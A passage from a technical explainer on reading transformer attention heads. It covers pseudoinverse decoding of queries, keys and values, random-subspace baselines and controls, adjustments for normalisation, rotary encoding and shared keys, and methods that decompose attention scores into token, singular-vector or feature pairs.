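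If a state contains only one strong token, decoding that token correctly is not evidence that W_Q or W_V selected it, because almost any 50 directions would have produced the same token.

### Two tokens in one state

The baseline changes when the state holds two tokens, as it does at the last letter of a rule. If B and C are equally strong, their scores after the projection are

score of B = e_BᵀPe_B + e_BᵀPe_C

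score of C = e_CᵀPe_C + e_BᵀPe_C

The cross-talk term is the same in both and cancels, so the winner is the token whose direction lies further inside the subspace. For a random subspace that is a coin toss. If one token is stronger, it wins more often, by an amount that depends on how many dimensions the subspace has:

| Strength of the weaker token, relative to the stronger | Stronger token wins with 50 dimensions | Stronger token wins with 110 dimensions |
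|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | About 68% | About 93% |
| 0.8 | About 84% | Over 99% |
| 0.5 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The last column shows why good ranks for the keys are weak evidence about W_K. If the copied letter is even 20% stronger than the original one, decoding from nearly any 110-dimensional subspace gives the copied letter. Randomly chosen directions would therefore produce the expected reading for the key, even without W_K.

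For values, by contrast, the same calculation suggests that the result is better than chance. The lens ranks B above C, so B is apparently the stronger token, and a random 50-dimensional subspace would rank B first at least half the time. C, the token expected for the value, would then have an average rank of about 1.5 or worse, but the reported average is 1.000.

A subspace that happened to favour certain letters could not produce a consistent choice between copied and original letters. This matters because the 4,096 puzzles all share one subspace, so they may not be independent trials. For example, one puzzle might contain the rule B>C and another the rule C>B. At the last letter of B>C, the state holds an original C and a copied B. At the last letter of C>B, it holds an original B and a copied C. If the model stored copies in the same directions and at the same strength as originals, both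 states would be B + C. Every projection would then return the same token for both, which would be correct for one rule and wrong for the other.

Twenty letters form 380 ordered pairs, and under this assumption exactly half of them would decode correctly in any subspace. Adjusting the threshold wouldn't raise that fraction. Tuning may have affected the exact ranks, but tuning alone could not have made the value decode to the original letter in every pair. The states must therefore encode the two roles differently, and the output of W_V must depend on that difference.

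The test is easier for queries because the alternative to the copied letter is always the same symbol, ">". A subspace containing little of that symbol's direction would give the expected letter nearly every time, as would a state in which the copied letter is stronger. A rank of 1.006 for queries is therefore much weaker evidence than a rank of 1.000 for values in rule completion.

### How a copy can differ from the original

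A copied letter passes through the first head's value and output matrices, so the state at its new position receives W_O W_V e_B (leaving out normalisation), which can point in a different direction from e_B. Bietti and colleagues studied this in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of characters. Some characters had a successor that stayed the same within a sequence but could differ between sequences. When the same characters played this role throughout training, the two-layer model predicted their successors with over 99% accuracy. With one layer, accuracy was around 55%.

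A simplified version of the model leaves the first head's value and output matrices at their random starting values. A random matrix turns an embedding into a vector nearly at right angles to the original. Each position then holds its own token in one direction and the previous token in another, so the second head can use the previous token for matching and the position's own token for its output.

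The logit lens would miss such a copy because it compares the state with the original token directions. In the puzzle model it finds the copies almost every time, so they must keep much of the original direction. That seems to conflict with the value readings, in which the copy disappears.

The two findings are compatible if the copy contains only the part of B that lies outside the value's kept subspace. Let P_V be the projection onto that subspace, and suppose the state at the last letter of B>C is

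x = e_C + 2(e_B − P_V e_B)

The numbers here are invented, with P_V keeping 0.39 of each letter's score and cross-talk left out. They show that one state can give all three readings:

| Reading | Score of B | Score of C | Decoded token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 2 × 0.61 = 1.22 | 1.00 | B |
| Key, keeping 0.86 of each score | 1.05 | 0.86 | B |
| Value | 0 | 0.39 | C |

The trained model may not use exactly this arrangement. One can check whether it does something similar by computing from its weights how much of W_O W_V e_B lies inside the second layer's kept value subspace for each of the 20 letters. If the share is low for every letter, that would explain why the value readings differ between a copy and an original.

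### Controls that would strengthen the result

A network with random weights would pass part of the test. Its first layer would spread attention almost evenly over the earlier positions, as Bietti and colleagues note for random embeddings. The state at C's position would then contain C and a faint blend of everything before it. C would probably be the only strong token in that state, so the value would decode to C without any training. But the key would also decode to C. The evidence from the trained model therefore depends on decoding B from the key and C from the value at the same position.

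The random-subspace baseline also leaves out things that a real state contains, above all a learned position vector. A better version would keep the trained model's states and replace only the subspace:

1. Collect the states at the last letters of rules in new puzzles.
2. Project each state onto many random 50-dimensional subspaces and decode the results.
3. Record how often the original letter comes first, separately for each pair of letters.
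4. Compare these rates with the rate for W_V's own kept subspace.

The comparison could also include W_Q's kept subspace, which has about as many dimensions as W_V's and was also learned in training, but for a different purpose. If projecting the same states onto it also returned C, the reading would not be specific to values.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends comparing results with those from partly trained checkpoints, and Maltoni and Ferrara already have suitable ones. At epoch 30, their model could complete only the first rules of a chain, so key and value readings at the same position should be distinct for those rules and still confused for later ones. If the readings were equally good for all rules, they would not reflect the circuit that performs the task.

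### Where the readings fall short

Maltoni and Ferrara acknowledge that their readings are not fully precise. Sometimes the expected token is not among the top two in the state, and sometimes the pseudoinverse does not return it first. Since the model's accuracy on the puzzles is close to 100%, at least some of these failures probably occur in puzzles it gets right. In those cases, the head finds the correct position even though the key decodes to the wrong letter.

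They also point out that a query and a key match as vectors rather than as tokens, and that these vectors carry other information too, such as position. In the example, the head searches for B to complete a rule. B occurs in the prompt as the end of A>B and as the start of B>C, and the first layer has copied it to the end of B>C. The head has to attend to the last of these positions, which the letter alone can't identify.

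Three features of the setting make decoding easier than it would be elsewhere, and Maltoni and Ferrara warn that the method may not transfer directly to larger models or more natural text:

- The model is shallow. A state in the second layer has received only one head's output, so it mostly contains its own token, its position and whatever that head copied.
- Input and output share one embedding matrix. An original letter therefore enters the state in the same direction that the unembedding later looks for.
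- The syntax is rigid. Every rule has the same three-character form, so the researchers know which letter to expect at every position and the model can rely on position to distinguish first letters from last ones.

Maltoni and Ferrara also tested models on finding paths through binary trees. The same two-layer architecture reached 99.7% accuracy after two epochs when it had to write the path from a leaf up to the root. They again found circuits based on induction heads, similar to those for rule completion. Accuracy was only 54% after 50 epochs in the opposite direction, which requires finding the whole route before writing the first step. A six-layer model with MLPs could solve that version, but they did not fully explain how it merges partial paths. The detailed decoding of queries, keys and values therefore comes from the simpler model and the simpler puzzle.

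Maltoni and Ferrara obtained all of these results by reading the model's vectors without changing them. The value matrix's selection of C is hard to attribute to chance, and the head attends to the position the account requires. But neither result shows that the model would write a different letter if someone replaced the part of the value that decodes to C.

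## Applying the method to large pretrained models

Maltoni and Ferrara used the truncated pseudoinverse only on small models they had trained themselves. The algebra also holds for large pretrained models, but these have many heads per layer and often compute their queries and keys in more complicated ways, which adds steps to the procedure. Their vocabularies also contain tens of thousands of tokens, so the right token is less likely to come first by chance.

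### One matrix per head

In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions and the states have 768 numbers, so a head's query matrix is 64 × 768. Model files often store the heads together. GPT-2's files put the query, key and value matrices of all 12 heads into a single 768 × 2,304 array, written for row vectors. To get one head's query matrix, one has to extract its 64 columns and transpose them. If the 12 query matrices stay stacked, they form a 768 × 768 matrix that is usually invertible, so its pseudoinverse returns the whole state and the reading isn't specific to any head.

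For a single head, even the full pseudoinverse returns only the projection of the state onto 64 of 768 dimensions, so truncation is no longer necessary. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that truncation may still help in models with several heads by discarding more information. Starting with the full pseudoinverse seems better, since it has no threshold to tune and doesn't depend on the scale of the coordinates inside the head.

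GPT-2 small also has no obvious point at which to truncate the singular values. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found that all its query, key and value matrices have the full rank of 64, although a few singular values are close to zero. They also computed the effective rank, which is 64 if all singular values are equal and approaches 1 if one dominates. The average effective ranks were fairly close to 64, but some heads had noticeably lower values.

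If the model runs in a 16-bit format, the pseudoinverse can magnify rounding errors when it divides by the few tiny singular values. Rounding to bfloat16, a common choice, can change a number by up to 0.4%. Projecting the state directly, in 32-bit precision, avoids the division.

The three models that Yamagiwa and colleagues studied differ in most of the features that matter for the remaining steps:

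| | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a state | 768 | 1,024 | 896 |
| Head dimension | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Share of dimensions one head reads | 8.3% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Query heads per layer | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| Key and value heads per layer | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Position encoding | Learned vectors added to the embeddings | ALiBi | Rotary |

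### Biases and normalisation gains

A head reads the state after the layer's normalisation, so the pseudoinverse returns part of the normalised state. Write u for the state after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With the layer's gain γ, its bias β and the query bias b, the query is

q = W_Q (γ ⊙ u + β) + b

Subtracting b alone leaves W_Qβ in the query, which is also the same for every text. To remove both constants, one can fold the normalisation into the matrix:

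W′_Q = W_Q D_γ C

b′ = W_Q β + b

Here D_γ is the diagonal matrix of gains, and C subtracts the mean. The vector to unembed is then W′_Q⁺(q − b′), the part of u that the head reads. With RMSNorm, C drops out, and usually so does β. Many recent models also have no biases in their attention matrices, and Ferrando and colleagues name Llama, PaLM and OLMo as examples.

Leaving the gain out of W_Q can change the decoded token. Suppose "cat" is at (1, 0), "dog" is at (0, 1), the state u is (2, 3), the gain is (2, 1), and W_Q is the identity matrix. The head receives (4, 3), so its query is also (4, 3). The pseudoinverse of W_Q maps this query to (4, 3), which decodes to "cat". With the gain folded in, W′_Q is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Its pseudoinverse maps the same query to (2, 3), which decodes to "dog", as u does.

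Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how much folding changes comparisons between heads in GPT-2 small. They listed the 60 strongest links between heads before and after folding, using two measures. 57 of the 60 links stayed the same when the measure depended only on the subspaces that the heads read from and write to, but only 16 did when singular values influenced the measure. This is another reason to start with the full pseudoinverse, which depends only on the subspace, although the test compared heads with each other and did not compare each head with itself before folding.

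The software may already have folded the weights. TransformerLens, the library on which Maltoni and Ferrara built their visualisation tool, used to do this by default when loading a model. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, a new loading class introduced in version 3.0.0, in April 2026, keeps the original weights unless the user asks for folding, and the old class was removed in September. The same analysis can therefore use different matrices depending on the version.

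### Rotary position encoding

At position i, rotary encoding turns pair m of a query's or key's coordinates by the angle iθ_m, where

θ_m = 10,000^(−2m / d_head), for m = 0, 1, …, d_head/2 − 1

(Models built for long texts often replace 10,000 with a larger number.) If R_i is the matrix that performs these rotations at position i, the score between a query at i and a key at j, before the division by √d_head, is

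(R_i q_i)ᵀ (R_j k_j) = q_iᵀ R_{j−i} k_j

It depends on the distance between the positions but not on the positions themselves. A rotation's inverse is its transpose, so a rotated query q_rot can be decoded with

x̂ = W_Q⁺ (R_iᵀ q_rot − b)

The order matters because the model adds the bias before it rotates the query. Recording the query before the rotation is simpler, if the software gives access to it. Values don't need this correction because the model doesn't rotate them.

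Forgetting the rotation produces errors that depend on position. The fastest pair turns by one radian per position, so at position 3 it has turned by 172 degrees, and the coordinates (1, 0) become (−0.99, 0.14). This lowers the scores of tokens that the pair should raise. In a head of 64 dimensions, the slowest pair turns by only about 0.008 degrees per position and stays almost intact. The resulting vector mixes correct and scrambled coordinates, and can still produce plausible words. Implementations also differ in which coordinates form a pair. Some pair neighbouring coordinates, while others pair each coordinate in the first half of the vector with one in the second half. Comparing x̂ with the direct projection of the state exposes both a forgotten rotation and a wrong pairing.

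The other position encodings in the table need no extra step. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to distance and doesn't change the queries or keys. GPT-2's learned position vectors are part of the state, so they remain in the decoded vector and can affect its top tokens.

### Normalised queries and keys

Some models normalise each query and key inside the head before rotating it. The open-weight Qwen3 models do this with RMSNorm and a learned gain g:

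q = g ⊙ (W_Q x) / rms(W_Q x)

After undoing the rotation, one divides by g entry by entry and then applies the pseudoinverse. One can't undo the division by the root mean square from q alone, but this doesn't affect the reading because the division changes only the vector's length, which the final normalisation rescales anyway. If the model also had a query bias b, one would need the query from before the normalisation, since subtracting b requires the original scale.

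### Shared keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which saves memory when generating text. Each layer of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct has 14 query heads, two key heads and two value heads, so each group of seven query heads uses the same keys and values. The pseudoinverse works as before, with one W_K and one W_V for each group. The decoded key at a given position is the same for all seven heads, so only the decoded queries can show how the heads differ in what they attend to.

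Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated this model's shared matrices so that every query head had its own copy. This is convenient for existing code, but the copies shouldn't be counted separately in the statistics, because a layer with 14 apparent key readings at a position has only two different ones.

### Keys and values compressed into a latent vector

Multi-head latent attention goes further and compresses each state into a short vector from which all heads compute their keys and values. In the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, a state of 7,168 numbers becomes a latent vector c of 512 numbers, and each of 128 heads computes a key and a value of 128 numbers from it:

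c_j = norm(W_D x_j)

k_j = W_UK c_j

v_j = W_UV c_j

The norm between W_D and W_UK is RMSNorm with a gain g, so apart from a scale factor, a single matrix, W_UK D_g W_D, maps the state to a head's key, and one can take its pseudoinverse. Applying the pseudoinverses of W_UK and D_g W_D separately generally gives a different vector, which would also produce the key but isn't the projection of the original state.

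Each key has another 64 numbers that are rotated to encode position, which the model computes directly from the state and shares among all heads. After undoing the rotation, one can decode this part on its own, or stack its matrix under the main part's matrix and decode the whole key. Queries also have a rotated and an unrotated part, and the model computes them from a latent vector of 1,536 numbers.

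One can also decode the latent vector itself. This shows what information is available to the heads' keys and values at a position, apart from the rotated part of the keys, but not which head uses which information.

### How strong must a token be to rank first?

In the small puzzle model, nearly any 50 of the 128 dimensions would have returned a token that dominated the state. The following idealised calculation, which is not a published result, estimates whether the same is true of GPT-2 small. It assumes that the state and the token directions have length one, that the token directions are random, and that the rest of the state is unrelated to them. It ignores the final normalisation.

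Let a be the size of the state's component along the direction of one token. As in the puzzle model's baseline, a random subspace with k of d dimensions keeps on average k/d of this component, which here gives the token a score of

a × 64/768 ≈ 0.083a

The scores of unrelated tokens again average zero, now with a standard deviation of

√k / d = 8/768 ≈ 0.010

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the largest of that many random scores is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above zero, or 0.044. In a random subspace, the token's score reaches this level when the token accounts for about 0.53 of the state's length (a ≈ 0.53), which gives it a roughly even chance of ranking first. If a state consists of four equally strong directions at right angles, each accounts for only 0.5 of its length, so a state that contains several tokens and a position vector may have no token that reaches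 0.53.

The size of the state cancels out of the result. The required share is the typical largest score, in standard deviations, divided by √k:

| Dimensions kept | Size of the vocabulary | Share needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (plain logit lens on GPT-2 small) | 50,257 | 0.15 |
| 64 (one head) | 50,257 | 0.53 |
| 32 (one head, truncated) | 50,257 | 0.75 |
| 16 (one head, truncated further) | 50,257 | More than 1 |
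| 128 (one larger head) | 150,000 | 0.40 |

Truncation therefore harms decoding more here than in the puzzle model. With 16 random dimensions, even a state made up of a single token would often decode to a different token.

A trained head can do much better than a random subspace. If its subspace keeps half of the token's direction instead of a twelfth, and treats the rest of the state as a random subspace would, a share of about 0.09 is enough. The plain logit lens needs a larger share because it doesn't remove most of the competing content, as the head does, so the pseudoinverse could reveal a token that the lens misses. Compared with the puzzle model, a correct reading in GPT-2 is stronger evidence, but a failed one is weaker because the token may be present but too weak to outrank the 50,256 others.

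Real token directions are not random and vary in length, and GPT-2's states tend to share common directions. These numbers can help in choosing how many dimensions to keep, but supporting a claim about a particular head requires a baseline measured on the model's own states.

### How much heads' subspaces overlap

Another head's subspace makes a natural comparison, but two heads may read similar information. Yamagiwa and colleagues measure the overlap with the projection kernel. If P and P′ are the projections onto the two subspaces, it is

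overlap = trace(PP′)

For two heads of GPT-2 small, the overlap ranges from 0, when the subspaces are at right angles, to 64, when they are identical. Random subspaces have an average overlap of 64²/768, or 5.33. Similarly, if one picks 64 of 768 boxes at random, twice, the two selections have an average of 5.33 boxes in common.

Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, comparing queries with queries, keys with keys and so on, the average was 7.65. This means that projecting a vector from one head's subspace onto another's preserves on average about 12% of its squared length, compared with 8.3% for a random subspace. The difference is modest for a single reading but far larger than the variation between random subspaces, which has a standard deviation of about 0.11 on the same scale as the 7.65 average. However, Yamagiwa and colleagues advise against treating random subspaces as a strict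 null hypothesis, because even the kind of pair closest to the random prediction showed a different spread.

Yamagiwa and colleagues found that a pair of heads with the same function, such as two induction heads, overlapped more than a non-matching pair about 81% of the time. Two induction heads may therefore give the same reading simply because they do the same job.

Latent attention can make the overlap between heads much larger. All main keys and values in a DeepSeek-V3 layer come from the same 512 dimensions. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces within those 512 dimensions would have an average overlap of 32, compared with 2.3 if they could lie anywhere in the state. The random subspaces used for comparison should therefore come from within the 512 dimensions.

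### Controls to run

Induction heads are a good place to start, because one knows what their queries, keys and values should contain. To find them in GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues used sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. The heads they identified include head 5 in layer 5 and head 9 in layer 6, counting from zero. As before, the query at the second A and the key at B's position should both decode to A, and the value at B's position to B. Four controls can then rule out different explanations for a correct reading:

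1. **Random subspaces of equal dimension.** Project the same state onto, say, 999 random 64-dimensional subspaces and record the rank of the expected token in each. If r of them rank it at least as high as the head does, the probability of doing so well by chance is about (r + 1)/1,000.
2. **Another head's subspace.** Use the same state with the query, key or value matrix of a head in the same layer that has a different function. If the expected token still comes first, the reading isn't specific to the original head. Functions can be hard to separate, however. Yamagiwa and colleagues classified head 7 in layer 10 as one that lowers the scores of names, but it also behaves like an induction head.
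3. **Shuffled tokens.** Shuffle the first half of the sequence and run the model again. The same tokens are present, but B now follows a different one. The key at B's new position should decode to its new predecessor. If it still decodes to A, the match with the original text was a coincidence.
4. **An untrained model.** Repeat the test on the same architecture with random weights. As in the puzzle model, the value may still decode to B, but the key should not decode to A. The query may pass too, because here its position holds A itself.

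A head's subspace may also favour some tokens whatever the text. To find them, Yamagiwa and colleagues subtracted the average unembedding vector from each token's vector, scaled the result to length one and measured its length after projecting it onto the subspace. For a random 64-dimensional subspace, this would be about 0.29. In the output matrices of GPT-2 small, they found that one head favoured personal pronouns and another punctuation. Listing the top-scoring tokens for W_Q in the same way would show whether a decoded query contains one of the head's usual tokens. Such a list doesn't establish what the head does. One head's list contained many political words, but when the researchers averaged the heads' effects on token probabilities over a large collection of web text, they found no meaningful pattern.

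There are so many possible readings that some can pass the random-subspace test by chance. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with a query, a key and a value, which makes 432 readings per position and 43,200 for a text of 100 tokens. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of passing by accident, about 43 would pass. As with logit lens heatmaps, one should therefore choose the head, the position and the expected token in advance.

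## Reading a query and a key together

An attention score depends on both a query and a key, but the pseudoinverse reading decodes each separately, so the tokens it returns may have had no effect on where the head attended. Other methods decompose the score itself into terms that each involve both the query and the key.

### Why separate readings can miss the match

Before the division by √d_head, the score between positions i and j is

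score_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

The score is a bilinear form, so it is linear in each state when the other is fixed. If both states are sums of directions, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of directions from the two states. Each term is a product, so a direction that is strong in the query still contributes nothing if the key lacks the direction that the QK matrix pairs with it.

Suppose W_Q and W_K are both the identity matrix, "cat" lies at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), and the query is (3, 1), which decodes to "cat". Two positions compete for the head's attention:

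| Position | Key | Decoded key | Score from "cat" | Score from "dog" | Total | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 4) | dog | 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4 | 85% |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | cat | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1.5 | 15% |

The head attends mostly to position 1, whose score comes entirely from "dog". Comparing the decoded tokens would lead a reader to expect position 2 instead, because its key and the query both decode to "cat".

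Matching tokens can also mislead because the QK matrix can give a matching pair a negative weight. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head like this in Claude Haiku 3.5. They generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. After subtracting averages, they found that a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign. This head would therefore avoid pairing a query that decoded to "France" with a key that decoded to "Paris", although a reader would naturally report the two as a match.

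### Translating the QK matrix into pairs of tokens

The QK matrix shows which directions a head pairs, and one can translate it into tokens without running the model on any text. Dar and colleagues do this with the embedding matrix E. Let E′ be a right inverse of E, a matrix for which E E′ is the identity. Inserting this product on both sides leaves the score unchanged:

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j = (Eᵀx_i)ᵀ (E′ W_Qᵀ W_K E′ᵀ) (Eᵀx_j)

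The outer factors are the two states' scores for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix in the middle has one row and one column per token, and each entry weights one pair of tokens.

The pseudoinverse of E is an exact right inverse, but Dar and colleagues use the transpose, E′ = Eᵀ, which is only an approximate one. The entry for tokens a and b is then

e_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K e_b

where e_a and e_b are the tokens' embeddings. This is the score that the head would give if the query's state held only a and the key's state held only b.

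They prefer the transpose because it loses less when only the top scores are kept. In one test, they drew 300 random vectors and computed the dot product of each pair from vocabulary scores, keeping only the 1,000 largest on each side. The average similarity to the true dot product was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudoinverse. The pseudoinverse did better when they kept many more scores, and the two performed about equally well on real states from GPT-2, which are what a QK matrix acts on. For attention, the better argument for the transpose may be that its entries are easy to interpret.

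The full procedure is short:

1. Multiply out W_Qᵀ W_K for one head, leaving aside biases and normalisation.
2. Multiply by Eᵀ on the left and E on the right.
3. List the pairs with the largest entries. The first token of each pair belongs to the query and the second to the key.

With GPT-2's vocabulary, the matrix has about 2.5 billion entries per head, so it is best to compute it in blocks and keep only the largest values. Dar and colleagues found interpretable patterns in the top pairs of a few of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads, but they picked those heads by hand, so the examples don't show how common such patterns are. They also compared rows of W_Q and W_K throughout the model and found that matching rows shared more of their top 100 tokens than randomly paired rows did.

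The list of pairs doesn't depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside the head, unlike the singular values of W_Q. But it assumes that states consist of token embeddings, which is a poor assumption for an induction head, because the key at B's position contains a copy of A that has passed through an earlier head. If we know which head made the copy, we can allow for this by multiplying the E on the key's side by that head's OV matrix. In models with rotary position encoding, the QK matrix changes with the distance between the positions, so the list is different for each distance.

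### Splitting one score along singular vectors

A list of token pairs describes a head in general, but it doesn't explain why the head attended to a particular word in a particular text. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, answer that question with the SVD of the QK matrix,

W_Qᵀ W_K = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

where each u_k is a direction in the query's state and v_k is its partner in the key's state. Their procedure is:

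1. Add one row and one column to the QK matrix for the biases, and append a 1 to every state. Compute the SVD. In GPT-2 small, each head has at most 64 nonzero singular values.
2. For the chosen positions, compute the 64 terms σ_k (x_iᵀu_k)(v_kᵀx_j), which add up to the score.
3. Find the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and discard it as noise.
4. Project the query's state onto the remaining directions u_k and the key's state onto the remaining v_k.

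For example, if the terms are 5, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.6 and −0.9, the last four add up to zero, so the first two account for the whole score of 8.

One can decode the two projections from step 4 into tokens by applying the unembedding. The choice of directions depends on both states, whereas the truncated pseudoinverse, which also decodes a projection of the state, selects directions by their singular values alone. In the "cat" and "dog" example, only the "dog" direction would remain for position 1, so both projections would decode to "dog".

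Franco and Crovella usually needed 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. But the rule in step 3 makes small numbers likely even when the score has no special structure. For example, if 64 independent random terms have the same spread and their sum is one standard deviation above zero, removing the four or five largest would typically bring the sum of the rest down to zero.

Stronger evidence comes from which terms remain. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The same terms kept recurring whenever a head put more than half of its attention on one token, and their number fitted what earlier research had found about the head. (In the table, 4.11 means head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero.)

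| Head | Function | Terms used |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous token | Mainly one |
| 8.6 | Helps to stop later heads from copying the subject, "John" | About six |
| 9.9 | Copies the name to the output | A larger but recurring set |
| 3.0 | Finds earlier copies of the current token | A broad range |

An attention head needs many directions to detect any repeated token, but it can detect the neighbouring position with just one.

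The selected directions also help trace where the information came from. Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head had written along the directions that a later head used, kept the smallest set of heads that supplied at least 70% of the total, and repeated the step from each of these. For head 9.9 at the last token, tracing with whole states pointed to many earlier heads. With only the selected directions, 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 stood out, and an earlier analysis of the task had already identified all three as important inputs. The full trace agreed less well with that analysis. Even after Franco and Crovella reduced the trace to its most frequent connections, only 52% of its heads appeared in the earlier analysis, and it included 69% of the heads in that analysis. Some of the extra heads may be real discoveries. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb and feeds into both 4.11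 and 8.6.

In tests of the connections, removing the selected part of an earlier head's output lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" in almost every case, and amplifying that part raised it. The changes to the states were tiny, and the cosine similarity between the old and new states was generally above 0.999.

A large term doesn't always explain why a head preferred one position to another, since the softmax cancels any term that is the same for every key. To compare position j with a rival j′, one can compute the difference for each term:

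σ_k (x_iᵀu_k) v_kᵀ(x_j − x_j′)

### Finding the subspace of a chosen feature

Singular vectors come without labels, and one feature may spread over several of them. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature that they choose in advance, such as the category of a word:

1. Collect queries that each call for some value of the feature, for example "fruit".
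2. For each query q, take one key k⁺ with that value and another key k⁻ without it. The two should be alike in every other respect.
3. Average the matrix q kᵀ over all pairs with a matching key to get C⁺, and over all pairs with a non-matching key to get C⁻.
4. Subtract to get ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻, and compute its SVD.
5. Count how many singular values it takes to reach 99% of the sum of squares. This estimates the feature's number of dimensions. The corresponding singular vectors give the feature's subspace in the queries and in the keys.

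The subtraction removes whatever the two kinds of pairs have in common. Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates, each holding a feature with value +1 or −1. Let q = (a, b), k⁺ = (a, c) and k⁻ = (−a, c), where a, b and c vary independently. Every product except a × a averages to zero, so C⁺ has a 1 in its top left corner, C⁻ has a −1 there, and all other entries are zero. ΔC therefore has a single nonzero entry, 2, and its one singular direction is the first feature's coordinate.

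Lee and colleagues tested the method on a single head that they had trained to find one of 16 items by two hidden features and report its label. They had constructed the data, so they knew how many dimensions each feature had. The method recovered both numbers as long as the features together had fewer dimensions than the head. They then swapped the parts of the right item's key and a randomly chosen item's key that lay in the two subspaces, and all the attention moved from the right item to the other. Swapping the parts in random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention.

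When the features had more dimensions than the head, the head stored them in overlapping directions (superposition), and the method no longer recovered the right numbers. Even when the head had enough dimensions, it split each feature into its independent coordinates instead of treating it as one unit. The method returns the feature the researcher defined, which may not be the unit the model uses.

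Some attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct pick out items of a requested category from a list. For these heads, the contrast for each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) had only one dimension. Swapping the resulting five-dimensional parts of two keys shifted far more attention from one category to another than a random swap did, but not all of it. The heads must therefore also use something outside these five directions.

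A second experiment used prompts with nine items in nine boxes, followed by a question such as "Which box is the jam in?" A head could find the box by the jam's position in the list or by the word "jam" itself. The feature for list position usually had two or three dimensions, and the feature for the item had nine or ten. Exchanging either feature shifted some of the attention, and exchanging both shifted most of it.

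To see how much each feature contributed to a score, Lee and colleagues split the query into three parts. If P_order and P_item are the projections onto the two subspaces in the queries, the parts are

q_order = P_order q

q_item = P_item (q − q_order)

q_rest = q − q_order − q_item

The dot product of each part of the query with a key is that part's contribution to the key's score. In one example, the item part contributed more than the list-position part, but its subspace is also larger. Some of the score remained unexplained. Splitting the score also revealed errors that might not show in the final attention weights, such as the list-position part favouring the wrong box.

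If the two subspaces overlap, the analysis attributes the shared part to whichever feature is projected out first. The shares also depend on the head's arbitrary coordinates, because stretching some coordinates changes which directions are at right angles. Repeating the analysis in different coordinates, as in Kim's audit, would show how stable the shares are.

### Attributing a score to pairs of features

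When researchers don't know which features to look for, they can use a dictionary that another method has already learned. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to write each state as a sum of a few directions out of a large collection, and researchers label each of these directions, or features, by looking at the texts in which it is active. If f_a is the direction of feature a, with strength α_a in the query's state and β_a in the key's, then

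score_ij ≈ Σ_{a,b} α_a β_b (f_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K f_b)

Each term corresponds to a pair of features, one from the query's state and one from the key's. The sum is approximate because the dictionary doesn't reproduce the states perfectly.

Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features to study heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The leading pair of features was a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head works like an induction head that matches sounds instead of tokens. No single token expresses either feature, so decoding the query and the key into the vocabulary would probably not have shown why the head attended there.

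In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head that avoids matching countries and cities put 87% of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The attribution showed an Ivory Coast feature in the query's state and a Zambian feature in the key's. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambian feature at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 8%. When they used the other 51 African countries instead, it was mostly well above 8%, with a median of 27%. This fits the head's preference for a country and a place that don't match.

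An attribution explains one score and may not reveal the general rule. Another head in the same model links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions paired a feature for the first token with a feature for the last three digits, which suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year, they found strong attention only up to 1986.

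Another difficulty is that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to learn features in fixed pairs, so that each query feature interacts with only one key feature. The simplest version, in which each feature is a single direction, didn't reproduce the attention patterns well unless many features were active at once. About 1,000 features accounted for nearly all of the reconstructed attention patterns, whatever the size of the dictionary, and all of these features were for induction. Many were interpretable, including one for surnames and one for syllables in words that start with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that single directions may be too simple and moved on to features with several dimensions.

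### Splitting the query and key matrices

Feature dictionaries describe the states that a head receives. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weight matrices into simple parts and finds out which ones the model needs on a given text. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write W_Q and W_K as sums of components,

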